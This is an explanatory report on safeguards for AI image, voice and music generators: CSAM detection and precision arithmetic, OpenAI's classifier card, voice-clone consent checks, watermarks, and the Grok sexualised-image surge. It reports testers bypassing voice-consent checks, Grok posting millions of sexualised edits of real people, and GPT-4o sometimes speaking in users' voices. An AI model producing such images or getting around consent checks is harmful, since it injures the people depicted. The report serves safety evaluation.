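A hash is a short string of digits that a program calculates from a file. With an ordinary hash, changing one pixel produces a completely different string. Perceptual hashing gives similar strings to pictures that look alike, so it can recognise a copy that someone has resized or compressed. In a simple version, each hash is a row of ones and zeros, and the program counts the differences:

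d(a, b) = number of positions in which a and b differ

The hashes 10110010 and 10110011 differ in one position, so the distance d between them is 1. The program reports a match if d is at or below a limit the operator sets. With a higher limit, the program catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated pictures.

A company needs both a hashing program and a list of hashes of confirmed CSAM. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* warns developers that some suppliers offer only one. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives companies' reports of CSAM in the United States, supplies several lists, including one for AI-made material. *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009, as the dominant matching tool.

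Hash matching can't recognise an image that nobody has confirmed before. A generator makes a new picture each time, so the method is more useful for checking uploads than generated output. Once someone has confirmed an AI-made image and added its hash to a list, other companies can block copies of it.

### Recognising new images

A classifier estimates how likely an unfamiliar image is to be CSAM. François and colleagues describe two ways to build one. Some developers train a model on images confirmed by NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline for reporting CSAM. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator to avoid training on abusive images. The first approach can pick up a wider range of signs, while the second repeats every mistake the age estimator makes. Customers usually can't find out which approach a supplier uses.

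Many products combine hash matching with a classifier. Hive's commercial service checks the hash first and sends the image to a classifier if nothing matches, according to its documentation, *CSAM Detection*. The classifier works on embeddings, and Hive deletes the original file after calculating them so that it doesn't store CSAM. The video company Runway uses both methods to scan everything its users provide, according to *Our Approach to Child Safety*.

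General moderation tools are not a substitute for dedicated CSAM detection. OpenAI's free moderation service has a text-only category for sexual content involving minors. If a developer submits a picture alone, the category's score is always 0, which the developer could mistake for a sign that the picture is safe. OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected CSAM to this service.

### Why people have to check the flags

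Suppose a service receives 10 million uploads, of which one in 100,000 is abusive. Its classifier has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000.

- Abusive images: 10,000,000 / 100,000 = 100
- Abusive images flagged: 90% of 100 = 90
- Harmless images flagged: 0.1% of 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000
- Precision: 90 / 10,090 ≈ 0.9%

If the service banned and reported the user behind every flag, it would accuse about 111 innocent people for each guilty one, assuming each image came from a different user. People therefore need to review the flags, which would take about 84 hours at 30 seconds per image.

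The general formula is:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of images that are abusive, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. With the same classifier, precision depends heavily on π:

| Share of images that are abusive | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 90.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |

To make half of the flags correct at the lowest share in the table, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about one harmless image in 110,000 without losing any recall. A service can also use the classifier's score to decide which images its reviewers see first. Google's Content Safety API does this by giving each image a review priority.

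### OpenAI's classifier

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images and gives a separate signal for CSAM that may be AI-made. OpenAI announced it in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, along with new warnings in ChatGPT. Approved organisations can use the classifier free of charge. They must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST, which develops free safety software, worked with OpenAI to connect the classifier to Coop, ROOST's tool for reviewing and reporting content.

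OpenAI published a model card for its classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A model card describes how a model works and how well it performs, and ROOST calls this the first for any CSAM classifier. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases through a partnership with NCMEC, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*.

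OpenAI evaluated the classifier both offline and online. An offline test uses labelled images kept out of training, so it can measure recall. An online test uses real traffic, which nobody has fully labelled. Reviewers can check the images that the classifier flags, but they don't know how many abusive images it missed. ROOST highlights the card's explanation of why precision can differ greatly between the two settings. The classifier in the table above would have 99.9% precision on a test set that was half abusive, but 0.9% on the uploads in the example.

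According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. OpenAI also said that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows from the first estimate. If the number of true flags stays the same and the total falls to 52% of what it was, precision rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

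That would save reviewers about 40 of the 84 hours in the example above. But a relative improvement does not show the actual precision, which could have risen from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 77%. It also shows little about recall, because the old and new tools could find the same number of abusive images and both miss many others.

Three companies that tested the classifier early reported different kinds of results:

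| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision for the highest scores only |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often the company acted |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations | Recall for one kind of material |

fal's 72% is far above the 0.9% in the example, but the two are compatible. fal counted only high-confidence flags, and abusive images may be more common in its traffic than one in 100,000. invideo AI's figure doesn't measure precision, because a company may have reasons not to ban a user even when a flag is correct. SafetyKit's 90% would be more informative with a false-positive rate for the same material.

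### Unequal protection and other limits

The most worrying result in the model card is that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Its miss rate for the first group was therefore roughly two and a half to four times as high as for the others. Reporting only overall recall would have hidden this difference.

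Rodriguez and colleagues warn that, if the test images are representative of real ones, abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected. They call on OpenAI to investigate the causes and show improvement. The cause could be too few training images of Black children or some other difference between the groups' images, and each would need a different remedy. The racial labels are also imprecise because they are estimates based on US categories, which don't measure physical appearance directly.

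OpenAI acknowledges other weaknesses. According to ROOST, the classifier performs less well on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI had not tested it on video. The lack of video testing matters for companies that offer video generators, because good results on still images may not carry over to compressed or blurred frames.

Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI, with good reason, for publishing these results. Other suppliers don't publish model cards for their CSAM classifiers, so customers can't tell whether a competing tool has a smaller or larger racial gap. François and colleagues counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM, with Thorn and Google supplying most of those that platforms disclose using. If one company publishes its classifier's weaknesses and its few competitors don't, it may look worse than they do even if its classifier is better.

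Camille François, who helped write both articles, is the founding president of ROOST, so these reviewers are not entirely independent of the launch. Their praise therefore deserves somewhat less weight, though they also drew attention to the card's most damaging figure.

One objection to publishing such figures is that they could show offenders where detection is weak. François and colleagues reply that determined offenders look for weaknesses anyway, and that secrecy keeps safety teams from adding other protections where a classifier performs badly. Their reply is convincing for broad measures such as recall by age group or race, which safety teams need to decide what to send to reviewers, but would be less so for examples of the specific images a classifier missed.

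The card can't show how OpenAI's classifier compares with others, because no common test exists. OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has begun research on the accuracy of CSAM detection tools.

### Legal ways to test

François and colleagues propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation keep a collection of confirmed abuse images on a closed server. Developers would submit their classifiers and receive scores broken down by type of material and group of children, without access to the images. Customers could then compare products on the same test. This would test detectors but wouldn't show what a generator can produce.

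Researchers can study generators with harmless stand-ins, such as the pictures of feet in the *Modal Aphasia* experiment. Some have used pictures of children wearing glasses to test whether filtering children out of the training data stops a generator from combining them with another concept. These experiments are legal and anyone can repeat them, but a safeguard that works on a stand-in may not work on abuse material.

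Auditors can also examine a model without having it generate anything. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a July 2026 press release, describes an audit that tests for harmful capabilities without prompting the model for illegal output. This could be especially useful for open-weight models that users have altered to make CSAM. The audit wouldn't show how often a commercial product's filters would let such material through.

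Directly testing whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) would require legal permission. In November 2025 the UK government announced plans to let authorised testers, including AI developers and child-protection organisations, run such tests. In the United States, OpenAI has supported a New York bill, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, which the company says would give clear legal protection to responsible efforts to detect, classify and monitor harmful AI-generated content.

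OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* also asks US states to make clear that their CSAM laws cover AI-made and digitally altered images. This would close gaps in laws written before such images were common. But it could also make testing riskier, because a wider definition covers more of what a tester might produce by accident. States that widen the definition would therefore have more reason to protect authorised testing at the same time.

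### What counts of AI-made material can show

Hotlines such as NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation publish counts of the material that they receive or find. ROOST cautions that these figures reflect rates of detection and reporting rather than the true volume of abuse. A simplified formula shows why:

reports = abusive items × share checked × recall × reports per item

Suppose that 10,000 abusive items circulate in each of two years. In the first year, companies check 20% of them with a tool that has 50% recall, and send one report for each item they find, 1,000 in total. In the second year, they check 40% with a tool that has 90% recall, and the total rises to 3,600. The number of reports has more than tripled, although the number of abusive items in circulation hasn't changed.

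Changes of this size are plausible because, according to ROOST, a small group of companies makes the overwhelming majority of reports to hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. If free classifiers lead more of these providers to report, the totals could rise while protection improves.

The last term in the formula also varies. In its account of reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2025, OpenAI says that it may submit several reports about the same user or piece of content, and that one report may contain many images. Its count also includes supplemental reports with further information about the worst cases. The number of reports therefore doesn't equal the number of offenders, children or distinct images. OpenAI reports uploads as well as requests, so a report from an AI company doesn't necessarily mean that its generator made anything.

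Counts of AI-made CSAM also depend on analysts correctly judging whether AI made each image. As generators become more realistic, analysts may mistake more of their output for photographs, which would make the count too low. Better tools for recognising AI-made images would raise it. Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026) says that AI-made material is still a small share of all CSAM. This material includes altered photographs of real children, so even a small share can involve many identifiable victims.

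## Voice and music generators: disclosures and product tests

A voice generator can do harm with words that no filter would block. For example, a stranger could imitate someone's daughter and say, "It's me. I've broken my phone, so call me back on this number." A check on the transcript, such as the one in Sora 2's safety stack, would correctly find nothing wrong with the words. Scammers have already used AI voices to pose as relatives in distress, celebrities and politicians, according to *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* by Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products. Voice products therefore need to control who seems to be speaking as well as what the voice says.

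A filter also has less time to check live speech. An image product can hold back a finished picture until the output filter has checked it, but a voice assistant plays the start of a sentence while it is still generating the end. If a filter needs two seconds of speech to recognise a voice, the listener will hear roughly two seconds of the wrong voice before the filter can stop it.

### Proof of consent

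Voice-cloning tools usually work from a recording the user uploads. The weakest consent check is a box the user ticks to confirm they have the right to clone the voice. This may help the company close an account later, but someone planning a fraud will tick the box anyway.

A stronger check makes the speaker take part. The product displays a consent statement, the speaker reads it aloud, and speech recognition confirms the words. Another network then converts the consent recording and the uploaded sample into embeddings, a and b. Recordings of the same person should have similar embeddings, so the product makes the clone only if:

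cos(a, b) ≥ t

The Stable Diffusion safety checker uses the same cosine similarity, but here a high score unlocks the tool. A threshold t that is too low may let in a brother with a similar voice, while one that is too high may reject the rightful speaker because of a cold or a cheap microphone. The product also has to establish that a live person is speaking, since neither the words nor the match proves it.

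These checks can exclude people with a good reason to want a clone. Someone who has lost their speech through illness can't read a statement aloud and may have only old recordings of their voice. Staff could review such cases individually, but that is slow and expensive.

Consumer Reports tried the checks of six companies in 2025, using existing audio of one of its employees. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) and NBC Miami describe what each company required:

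| Company | Proof of consent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | A ticked box or similar statement | No technical barrier |
| Resemble AI | A recording made in real time | Testers easily got past it |
| Descript | A recorded consent statement | Somewhat effective, but possible to bypass |

NBC Miami called the statement used in Descript's check difficult to falsify without another cloning service, while IT Brew reported that the check was easy to bypass. Both accounts can be true, because the difficulty depends on what other tools the attacker can use. A careless check at one company can therefore help an attacker get past a stricter check at another.

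A single attempt is enough to show that a company only requires users to tick a box, but not how often the checks at Resemble AI and Descript would fail with other voices or less skilled users. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* lists further limits of the study, including its small sample, its reliance on information from the companies, and the lack of replies from some of them.

Consumer Reports also criticised companies for not collecting identifying information from customers who make voice clones. This information helps investigators trace whoever made a clone and makes it harder for a banned user to open a new account, but it doesn't prove that the speaker consented. Collecting it also requires honest customers to give the company more personal data.

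### Lists of protected voices

A company can also refuse to clone certain people's voices, even if the user claims to have consent. It stores an embedding of each protected voice and compares every upload with all of them. ElevenLabs announced a list of "no-go voices" in early 2024, starting with candidates for US president and British prime minister.

That spring, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested six voice tools: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Descript, Invideo AI and Veed. It used the voices of eight politicians, including Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Emmanuel Macron, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Attack of the Clones* (2024). The center's *Political deepfakes are harming elections* (2024) adds that the researchers gave each tool five false statements, including one in which Trump warned people not to vote because of bomb threats.

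The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested six voice-cloning tools with eight voices and five false statements, for 40 runs per tool. The tools produced the false statement in 193 of the 240 runs, or 80%, according to its report *Leading AI voice-cloning tools ‘easily manipulated’ to produce convincing election disinformation* (2024). Invideo AI also wrote entire disinformation speeches. Speechify and PlayHT failed every test, according to Data Phoenix's *Leading voice cloning tools are alarmingly easy to manipulate*, so they account for 80 of the failures. The other four tools failed 113 of their 160 runs, or 71%.

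The 240 runs are closer to 48 separate trials, one for each pairing of tool and politician, because a tool that accepts Macron's voice for one statement will probably accept it for the other four. Blocked voices can't explain all 47 safe runs, since each completely blocked voice would add five and 47 isn't a multiple of five. At least two runs must have ended safely for another reason, such as a filter on the words.

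The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024) concludes that some tools effectively blocked cloning of particular politicians' voices, while others "appear to have not even tried". A list of blocked voices can therefore protect the people on it.

It is hard to extend a list to everyone. Suppose the comparison wrongly matches an innocent upload to a given protected voice once in 1,000 times. If the errors are independent, the chance that the upload matches at least one of K protected voices is:

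1 − (1 − 0.001)^K

With 50 names on the list, the product would wrongly reject about 5% of uploads, and with 1,000 names, 63%. A better voice-matching network would allow a longer list, but the list still couldn't include people who have never given the company a recording. A consent check avoids both problems because it compares only two recordings, however many people the product has to protect.

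ElevenLabs' rules required permission from the speaker, and the company had announced extra protection for leading candidates. But in the 2025 test, ticking a box was still enough to clone the voice of a Consumer Reports employee. The relatives whom scammers imitate have no more protection than that employee, since no company is likely to have them on a list of protected voices.

Protected lists also require a company to recognise people by their voices, which can be a privacy risk. OpenAI trained GPT-4o's voice mode to refuse requests to identify a speaker by voice. It correctly refused 83% of these requests in an early version and 98% at launch, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). A company can reduce the risk by keeping the matching inside its safety system and never telling the user whose voice it found.

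These tests are old for such a fast-moving market, and any of the companies may have changed its checks since. They are also much smaller than the tests of image filters, some of which used thousands of labelled pictures. One of the two published voice tests consisted of 240 runs, and the other used a single employee's voice. Legal barriers may be part of the reason the tests are so limited. In testimony to the US Senate about deepfakes, Brookman (2025) cited earlier Consumer Reports work on how such barriers affect audits in the public interest.

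### Products with a fixed set of voices

OpenAI avoids most questions of consent in ChatGPT by offering only preset voices, which it made with voice actors. It still needed a safeguard, because during testing GPT-4o occasionally answered in the user's own voice without being asked to.

OpenAI responded by training the model on example answers that kept to the voice sample in the system message, and by adding an output classifier that compared the speech with the chosen voice as the model spoke. If the voices didn't match, the classifier stopped the output. OpenAI tested the classifier on clips of its other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings. Recall was 100%, and precision was 96% in English and 95% in other languages.

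The perfect recall is less certain than it looks, because the card doesn't give the number of clips. If a test finds no misses among n independent cases, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate is about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 clips and 0.1% for 3,000. OpenAI also counted only "meaningful" deviations from the preset voice, so the result depends on its judgement of what was meaningful.

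As with the CSAM classifiers, precision would probably be lower in ordinary use, where wrong voices are rare. If wrong voices made up a tenth of the test cases but occurred in only one real conversation in 1,000, fewer than one in five of the stopped conversations would contain one. OpenAI acknowledged that it disconnected more non-English conversations than necessary. Erring toward disconnection is probably sensible, since users can restart a conversation but can't undo the experience of hearing a machine speak in their own voice.

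OpenAI's newer voice models, GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini, can listen and speak at the same time. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) states that they too use preset voices in ChatGPT, with safeguards against imitating real people. For the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), red-teamers tested the models without the surrounding filters. They found that the models complied with OpenAI's policy on voice cloning and impersonation by default, so the company concentrated on other risks, such as sexual content and self-harm.

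This result is stronger than the 2024 one in one respect, because it concerns the model's own behaviour and would hold even if a classifier failed. But the GPT-Live card gives neither the number of cloning attempts nor the failure rate, so readers can check less about voice identity than they could with the older card. OpenAI has since listed a separate card for GPT-Live-1.1.

OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) tells businesses that want a custom voice to contact the sales team about eligibility. OpenAI therefore checks the customer before any check on a recording. The announcement doesn't specify who is eligible or what proof of consent OpenAI requires.

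### Checking the words

OpenAI transcribed both sides of GPT-4o's voice conversations and ran the transcripts through its existing text moderation model, because a classifier that recognises only voices would allow an approved voice to read out bomb-making instructions.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o's text safeguards carried over to speech by converting written test prompts to audio with a speech generator and grading transcripts of the answers. For safety, the model scored 0.95 on text and 0.93 on audio. For avoiding over-refusal, it scored 0.81 on text and 0.82 on audio. Reusing existing tests saved work, but synthetic speech is cleaner than a call from a busy street. The GPT-4o System Card reports anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes, poor sound quality and interruptions made the model less safe.

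Transcripts also omit tone, which can make the same sentence a joke or a threat. A breathless delivery can make innocent words sexual. OpenAI considered erotic and violent speech potentially more harmful than the same content in text, so it blocked such speech when the transcript of the user's request contained erotic or violent language. This catches an explicit request but not a sexual performance of an innocent script.

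For GPT-Live, OpenAI used synthetic speech and recordings from users who had agreed to share them. It compared the new models with those behind Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's previous voice feature. Higher scores mean safer behavior.

| Category | Users' recordings: old model | Users' recordings: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech: old model | Synthetic speech: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
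| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

The results for emotional reliance show why real recordings are valuable. On synthetic speech, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.91, up from the old model's 0.72. On users' recordings, it scored lower than the old model, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI explains that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and include persistent attempts to steer the model towards unsafe answers.

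The comparison probably favours the new model somewhat. OpenAI used users' recordings to build the test around cases that the old models handled badly. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the old model would also have done better on some of those cases if OpenAI had tested it again. But the rise from 0.74 to 0.97 for illicit behaviour is probably too large for this effect alone to explain.

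No category in the table covers whose voice the listener hears. A product could score 1.00 in every row and still imitate a politician perfectly, so these scores cannot replace a test of voice identity.

Red-teamers worried that false claims might be more persuasive when GPT-4o spoke them. OpenAI tested this with more than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races. GPT-4o's audio clips changed opinions 78% as much as clips recorded by people, and its conversations changed them 65% as much as conversations with a person. These results are somewhat reassuring about an unfamiliar assistant's voice, but they provide little evidence about cloned voices, which deceive listeners by exploiting their trust in a particular person.

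### Audio watermarks

An audio watermark is a faint pattern in the sound that a detector can find but a listener shouldn't notice. In a simple version, the company has a secret sequence w, made of +1s and −1s, and adds a very quiet copy of it to the original sound, x:

y = x + αw

Here α sets the strength of the mark. The detector multiplies each sample of the file by the matching entry in w and takes the average. The original sound has no relation to w, so its contribution averages out to nearly zero, and the result for a marked file is close to α.

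Watermarks are harder to detect in short clips because the original sound has less time to average out. Suppose the watermark is 1% as strong as the sound, the file has 16,000 samples per second, and the samples are independent. After one second, the detection score would typically be only 1.3 standard deviations above the average for unmarked sound, which could easily be chance. After 25 seconds, it would be 6.3 above, which is strong evidence. Real sound is less random and real watermarks are more sophisticated, but the watermarks also have to survive compression, editing and re-recording.

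On July 31, 2026, OpenAI began adding Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark to supported audio from GPT-Live, in both ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI's public verification tool can now check audio files, and other organisations can build the check into their own products. A newsroom could use this to check a suspicious recording, but OpenAI's announcement does not include a detection rate for short, compressed or edited clips.

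The watermark is much less useful to someone answering a phone call. They would need a phone or network that checked the audio as it arrived, and the caller could have used a generator that adds no watermark. A negative result shows only that the detector didn't find that particular watermark, but a frightened parent might mistake it for proof that the voice is real.

### Filters for songs

Music generators produce whole songs, often with singing, from a description or the user's own lyrics. A song can infringe someone's rights through its words, its melody, its recording or the singer's voice, and each needs a different check.

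A prompt filter can reject prompts that name artists, but as with the name rules for DALL·E 3, users may get a similar result by describing a singer's era, genre and manner. A lyric filter checks the user's text for sequences of words that also appear in a database of songs. "I will always love you" is a famous line but also an ordinary sentence, so the filter needs a longer match before it can reasonably block anything.

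Many systems recognise recordings by their audio fingerprints. The system turns the sound into a spectrogram, finds the strongest peaks, and stores their frequencies and the time between them. If enough peaks in a new file match those of a known song in the same order and spacing, the system reports a copy. A service can check uploads this way before generation and finished songs afterwards.

Fingerprints are good at finding copied recordings but can miss a new performance of the same tune. Suppose the original has a peak at 440 hertz followed by one at 660. If a generator produces the melody a semitone higher, the peaks move to about 466 and 699, and neither frequency matches. The ratio between them is still 1.5, so a program that compares ratios would recognise the interval. But many songs contain that interval, so the program needs to match a long stretch of melody to avoid blocking unrelated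 music. Neither method would detect an imitation of a real singer's voice in a new song, because that requires voice matching.

OpenAI avoided these difficulties with GPT-4o by blocking music altogether. It built filters to detect music in the model's output and instructed the early version of Advanced Voice Mode not to sing. It planned to track how well these measures worked but gave no figures in the system card. A voice assistant loses little from a blanket ban on music, but a company that sells songs can't use one.

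Record companies have sought controls on music generators through the courts. Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio, two of the best-known services, in June 2024 over the use of their recordings in training. When Universal and Udio settled in October 2025, they announced that users' songs would stay inside Udio's service and that Udio would add fingerprinting and filtering. Warner's settlement with Suno the following month restricted downloads to paying users and capped how many they could make.

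The announcements don't specify how many copied songs the filters must catch or how many original songs they may block by mistake. The evidence on music filters is therefore even more limited than the evidence on voice tools, which includes counts of failures. The limits on downloads may matter more than the filters, because they don't depend on recognising a copy. A song that gets past Udio's fingerprinting but stays inside its service is much less likely to compete with the original on a streaming site.

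## Grok in 2025 and 2026: safeguards observed in mass use

Grok is the chatbot built into the social network X. From March 2025, users of X could ask it for a picture in a public conversation, and it posted the result there, whereas Udio agreed to keep its users' songs inside its own service.

At the end of that year, users used the feature on photographs of women and children, and Grok posted millions of sexualised pictures in less than two weeks. Outsiders can rarely see what ordinary users get from an image generator, but here they could collect and count the pictures.

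Grok's developer, xAI, became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and is now called SpaceXAI. X Corp., a sister company, runs the social network X.

### Design choices before the surge

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the product developed, drawing on the companies' written answers. About a month after the @Grok account began making pictures, xAI let it edit them too. Users could tag the account under a photograph and describe a change, and the edited picture appeared in the same thread. In July 2025, xAI switched to Grok Imagine, a generator that better preserved the face in the original photograph. In late December, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the network, including other people's. The button took users to Grok's website.

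Users could tag @Grok in reply to a photograph without asking the person in it. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the Paris non-profit AI Forensics, found that 97.5% of replies tagging @Grok, for any purpose, came from someone other than the original poster.

Someone who wanted a fake sexual image of a colleague used to need a suitable program, a photograph, time to generate the image, and somewhere to publish it. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that Grok combined all of this in a single public reply. The victim's followers were often the first to see it.

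xAI also wanted Grok to make sexual content. It introduced a "Spicy Mode" in August 2025, according to TechSpot. A company that bans all nudity can use a fairly simple output filter, but one that sells sexual pictures also has to establish whether the person shown is real and has agreed. In its public replies, Grok usually refused to produce full nudity but would put people from photographs in revealing clothes, as the article *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes. A filter that looks only for nudity would pass most such pictures.

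xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it used prompt and output filters on Grok, including classifiers that looked for words such as "child", and lists of hashes of known CSAM. Its rules banned pornographic depictions of a person's likeness. But the system prompt in use in December 2025 had no rule against sexual edits of real adults.

In its privacy assessment, xAI rated the occasional generation of sexual deepfakes as a "low" risk, given its safeguards, and didn't consider that large numbers of users might make them. It saw no need to assess the @Grok account separately, because it considered the account only another way to reach existing features. The commissioner disagreed, since the account published its pictures to everyone who could see the thread. xAI also had some warning, because the technology site 404 Media had reported in May 2025 that Grok would digitally undress women publicly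 on X.

### Counting the pictures

On December 31, Elon Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

The best-known estimate of how many were sexual is from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. It took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had posted between December 29 and January 8, and used an AI tool to help classify them. The tally in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* is 12,995 sexualised images, 101 of which probably showed children. The Center then scaled these counts up to all of Grok's images from the period, about 4.62 million:

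4,620,000 × 12,995 / 20,000 ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images

4,620,000 × 101 / 20,000 ≈ 23,000 sexualised images of children

With a random sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the larger figure is narrow, from about 2.97 to 3.03 million. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so its interval is proportionally much wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000.

Mistakes by the classifier could matter more. If it caught 95% of the sexualised images and wrongly flagged 20% of the others, the true share would be 60% instead of 65%, or about 2.8 million images. The count of children is more sensitive to such mistakes. If the classifier mistook one in 1,000 of the remaining images for a sexualised child, about 20 of the 101 would be errors. Nobody can tell a person's exact age from a picture, particularly one that a generator has altered.

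The Center counted as sexualised any photorealistic image of a person in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids. It didn't look at the prompts, so Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* cautions that the total mixes altered photographs of real people with scenes made from text alone. The total would also include an image made for a woman who asked Grok to put her in a swimsuit, so the number made without consent must be lower than the estimated 3 million.

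Other researchers counted different things:

| Source | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 – January 8 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 – January 8 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Bouchaud | December 25 – January 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 images |
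| Genevieve Oh, deepfake researcher | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |

Oh's count appeared in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The Center's estimate works out to about 11,400 images an hour and the Times's to about 8,300, so all three figures are within a factor of two of each other.

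The Times ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the images were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. Its figure of 41% is lower than the Center's 65% only partly because it left out men. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. Applying that share to the Center's figure gives 53%, still well above 41%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the Times's deliberately conservative approach and the Center's inclusion of ordinary swimwear.

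The Center is a campaigning organisation that Musk had sued in 2023, which is a reason to check its estimate against another source. The Times's figure is also in the millions. The estimate for children has weaker support. Bouchaud examined by hand the images of people who looked 18 or younger and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire. At that rate, 4.62 million images would include about 7,000, less than a third of the Center's figure of 23,000. Bouchaud's sample ended on January 1, before most of the surge, and the two studies used different definitions, so the gap does not show that either estimate is wrong. It is safe to conclude that there were thousands of such images, but the Center's exact figure is uncertain.

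### What public posts leave out

All these counts cover images that the @Grok account posted publicly. Images made in Grok's app or website stay private unless the user shares them, and users have more reason to make the most explicit material there. The Internet Watch Foundation found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. Wired reported in January that AI Forensics had recovered about 800 pieces of content made with the app or website, and that almost 10% showed photorealistic, very young-looking people in sexual acts. That collection wasn't a random sample, so the 10% figure can't be applied to the whole service.

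xAI couldn't fill the gap itself. When the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked how many harmful deepfakes the app and website had produced, the company replied that it had no reliable way to tell. X Corp. reported removing 126 posts with CSAM or non-consensual intimate imagery after complaints from users in Canada. That is a count of successful complaints, and a victim who never saw the picture couldn't have made one.

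Public samples also miss posts that users or moderators removed before the researchers collected their data. The samples don't show how many people saw each picture or copied it elsewhere.

### xAI's changes and later checks

X Corp. started its crisis protocol on December 28, and the companies began searching for harmful posts. The first technical restrictions came 11 days later.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What remained possible |
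|---|---|---|
| January 8 | Only paying users could get pictures from @Grok, which also began to block sexual edits of real people | Free editing with X's button and through Grok's app and website |
| January 14 | A worldwide block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing, and a regional block on generating such pictures where they are illegal | Sexual pictures from the app and website |
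| March | The app and website closed their Imagine section to free users | Sexual edits for some paying users |
| By June | Better detection of minors and of requests to remove clothing | Sexualised deepfakes of famous women still on Grok, according to Wired |

The restrictions probably had a large effect on X. AI Forensics repeated its analysis on January 13 and 14 and found people in minimal attire in close to 10% of sampled images, down from 53%. Most of that fall must have come before the changes of January 14 could take effect. The paywall or the first block may have caused it, but the international outcry may also have caused it by giving users a reason to stop.

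A week after the second announcement, Conger and colleagues reported that @Grok mostly ignored requests to put people in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. A filter that checks for particular garments, rather than for whether the edit sexualises someone, can produce this result.

xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had extended its blocks to every version of Grok on January 14. But The Times found on January 22 that the app and website still made sexual content, and CBS News reported four days later that Grok could still undress people without their consent. These accounts could all be accurate if xAI introduced a filter that often failed.

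X Corp. later reported that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner objected that the original total was unknown. If it was 3 million, 1.5 million would remain, but halving a much smaller total might be a success. xAI supplied no figures for the app and website.

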